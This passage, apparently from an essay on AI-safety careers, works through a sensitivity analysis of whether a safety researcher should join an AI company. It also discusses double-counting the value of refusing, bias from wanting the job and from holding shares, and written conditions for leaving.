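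Asking the company about its other finalists would probably tell her more than another hour with the formula.

### Using ranges

Using a single figure for each input makes the result look more certain than it is. The safety researcher could write down a low and a high value for each input, then vary one input at a time while holding the others fixed.

| Input | Value used | Range | Net effect over that range |
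|---|---|---|---|
| Steering effect (s) | 12 | 4 to 20 | −2.3 to +13.7 |
| Outside value (o) | 4 | 10 to 1 | −0.3 to +8.7 |
| Harm per worker (h) | 2 | 5 to 0.5 | +2.4 to +7.35 |
| Refusal value (f) | 0.1 | 1 to 0 | +4.8 to +5.8 |
| Quality gap (g) | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0 | +5.3 to +6.1 |
| Added share (r) | 0.9 | 1 to 0.7 | +5.5 to +6.1 |

Only s and o can change her answer on their own, so she can stop worrying about who would replace her and spend her time finding out what she could achieve in this post and in the best job outside.

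Changing one input at a time misses cases where two are wrong together. Suppose she thinks s is equally likely to be 4, 12 or 20, and o is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 10. Joining lowers the risk in six of the nine combinations and raises it in the other three, and the average is +4.7.

But the nine combinations aren't equally likely if the same talent would make her effective in either place. If a low s always goes with a low o, and a high s with a high o, only three combinations remain, with results of +0.7, +5.7 and +7.7. The average hasn't changed, but joining is now better in all three. Anyone whose spreadsheet draws each input independently from its range will miss this.

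Some ranges should also be much wider on one side. In the skewed model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, the median safety worker removes only 31 risk units in a career, while the mean is 286, which is higher than the 269 for a worker at the 90th percentile. Over a 30-year career, the median works out to about three units every three years and the mean to about 29. If the researcher replaced her o of 4 with 29, her result would fall to about −19. But keeping her s at 12 would be a mistake, because if she has a small chance of doing something extraordinary outside the company, she probably has a small chance of doing it inside too.

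### Keeping lost labour out of the refusal value

The 10.5 units in a × h already measure the delay the specialist would cause by refusing, since the company would struggle without her. It is easy to count her labour twice by also adding those units to f, as part of what her refusal achieves. That would raise f to 20.5 and lower her result to −23.

She can separate a × h from f by imagining that illness forces her to decline the job. The company would lose the same labour, but nobody would see a protest. Whatever would happen in that case belongs in a × h, and only what would happen because people know she refused, and why, belongs in f.

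Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Only what readers did because of the post would count towards f.

Coxon could speak as an insider only because he had taken the jobs. Someone who joins can still resign later, so f should include only what she loses by not refusing now. If the specialist thinks the option of resigning in public later is worth 4 units, her f falls from 10 to 6, and her result is −8.5. She should then leave that option out of s, because including it would count it twice.

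### An estimate from someone who wants the job

The steering effect is the easiest figure to inflate, because nobody can observe what the replacement would have done. The safety researcher also learns about it largely from people at the company. 80,000 Hours expects most of them to be honest about the good their work does, but warns that a company's staff tend to believe in its decisions. It suggests giving more weight to actions that require the company to give something up, such as large expenditures and corporate deals.

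Shares can also bias the estimate, and the bias continues after she joins. One reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting shares when his own evaluation might suggest that further training was unsafe and cost him a great deal of money.

Nobody knows the right discount, so it helps to work out how large a discount would change each answer. The safety researcher breaks even at an s of 6.3, so she could have overestimated her influence by nearly a factor of two and still be right to join. The engineer who would divide her time breaks even at an s of 7 if r is 0.4, so cutting her estimate by one-eighth removes her case for joining. If both cut their estimates by a quarter, the researcher's result is still +2.7, but the engineer's falls from +1.0 to −1.0.

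The record of people in similar posts is a better basis for the discount. Suppose those people removed four units on average, counting those who achieved nothing. If the researcher gives that average and her own estimate of 12 equal weight, her s is 8 and her result is +1.7. Joining remains the better choice as long as her own estimate deserves more than about 29% of the weight.

She would need some correction of this kind even if she didn't care which job she got, because someone who compares five jobs and takes the one with the highest estimate will often pick the job she overestimated most. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cites a 2011 post in which Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against taking expected-value estimates literally even when they are unbiased.

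### Conditions for leaving

The researcher's +5.7 depends on facts that could change after she starts, so she can write down in advance which changes would matter and what she will do about each. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* proposes that people at AI companies publicly commit to "yellow lines", at which they would seriously reconsider, and "red lines", at which they promise to leave. The researcher could draw a red line at any change that would make her total negative, and a yellow line at any change that would lower it but leave it positive.

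| What she would observe | Input that changes | New result | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager assigns her to training for more than three months | s falls to 3, h rises to 7.5 | −9.35 | Red |
| Her team has no access to the company's best unreleased model for three months | s falls to 5 | −1.3 | Red |
| The company hires ten more people to do the same safety work | s falls to 7 | +0.7 | Yellow |
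| An outside institute offers her a post where she would remove nine units | o rises to 9 | +0.7 | Yellow |
| The company brings a release forward because of her team's methods | h rises to 4 | +3.5 | Yellow |

A transfer to training does the most damage, because she would lose most of her steering effect and do more dangerous work at the same time:

3 − (1.1 × 7.5) − 4 − 0.1 = −9.35

The transfer may look minor. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles. A manager might likewise ask her for a few weeks' help before a launch, and then for a few more. She can use the three-month limit to tell when helping out has become a different job.

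After a yellow line, she should redo the whole calculation for the remaining time, comparing staying with leaving. Her o may have risen because of what she has learned, and f is now the value of resigning. Two yellow lines can amount to a red one. For example, if the company hires the ten people and the institute makes its offer, her result is −4.3.

The wording of a condition for leaving matters as much as its subject. "I will leave if Anthropic violates its safety policy" might not have applied in February 2026, when the company replaced the policy with one that dropped its pledge to pause. Someone who relies on a particular promise should copy it out, with the date, and treat its removal as a breach.

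Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 to neither participate in nor support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Dean would therefore have to quit if Google let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. But the pledge didn't mention an employer's contracts, and Google's contract included a non-binding clause about human oversight of such weapons. A signatory who wanted to stay could have argued that the pledge didn't require leaving. Dean left later in 2026 to launch a start-up, and Turner notes that no public information connects his departure with the deal.

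Written conditions can also become a formality. In *When would you leave Anthropic?*, Lovkush recalls suggesting public red lines to an Anthropic capabilities researcher at a party. The researcher replied that people would copy and paste a standard statement with no consequences. Lovkush then proposed a private conversation with an outsider every six months. The researcher said at first that this would feel like an inquisition, but seemed to accept that it would be useful. Lovkush admits to remembering the evening poorly, and doubted that the researcher would act on the idea.

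This is a good objection to statements such as "I will leave if the company becomes irresponsible". It is a weaker objection to the conditions in the table, because an outsider with a copy of them can ask whether each event has happened.

A conversation every six months would also catch changes that nobody thought to write down. It makes sense to hold one a month or two before any large block of shares vests, because that is when waiting a little longer will seem most reasonable.
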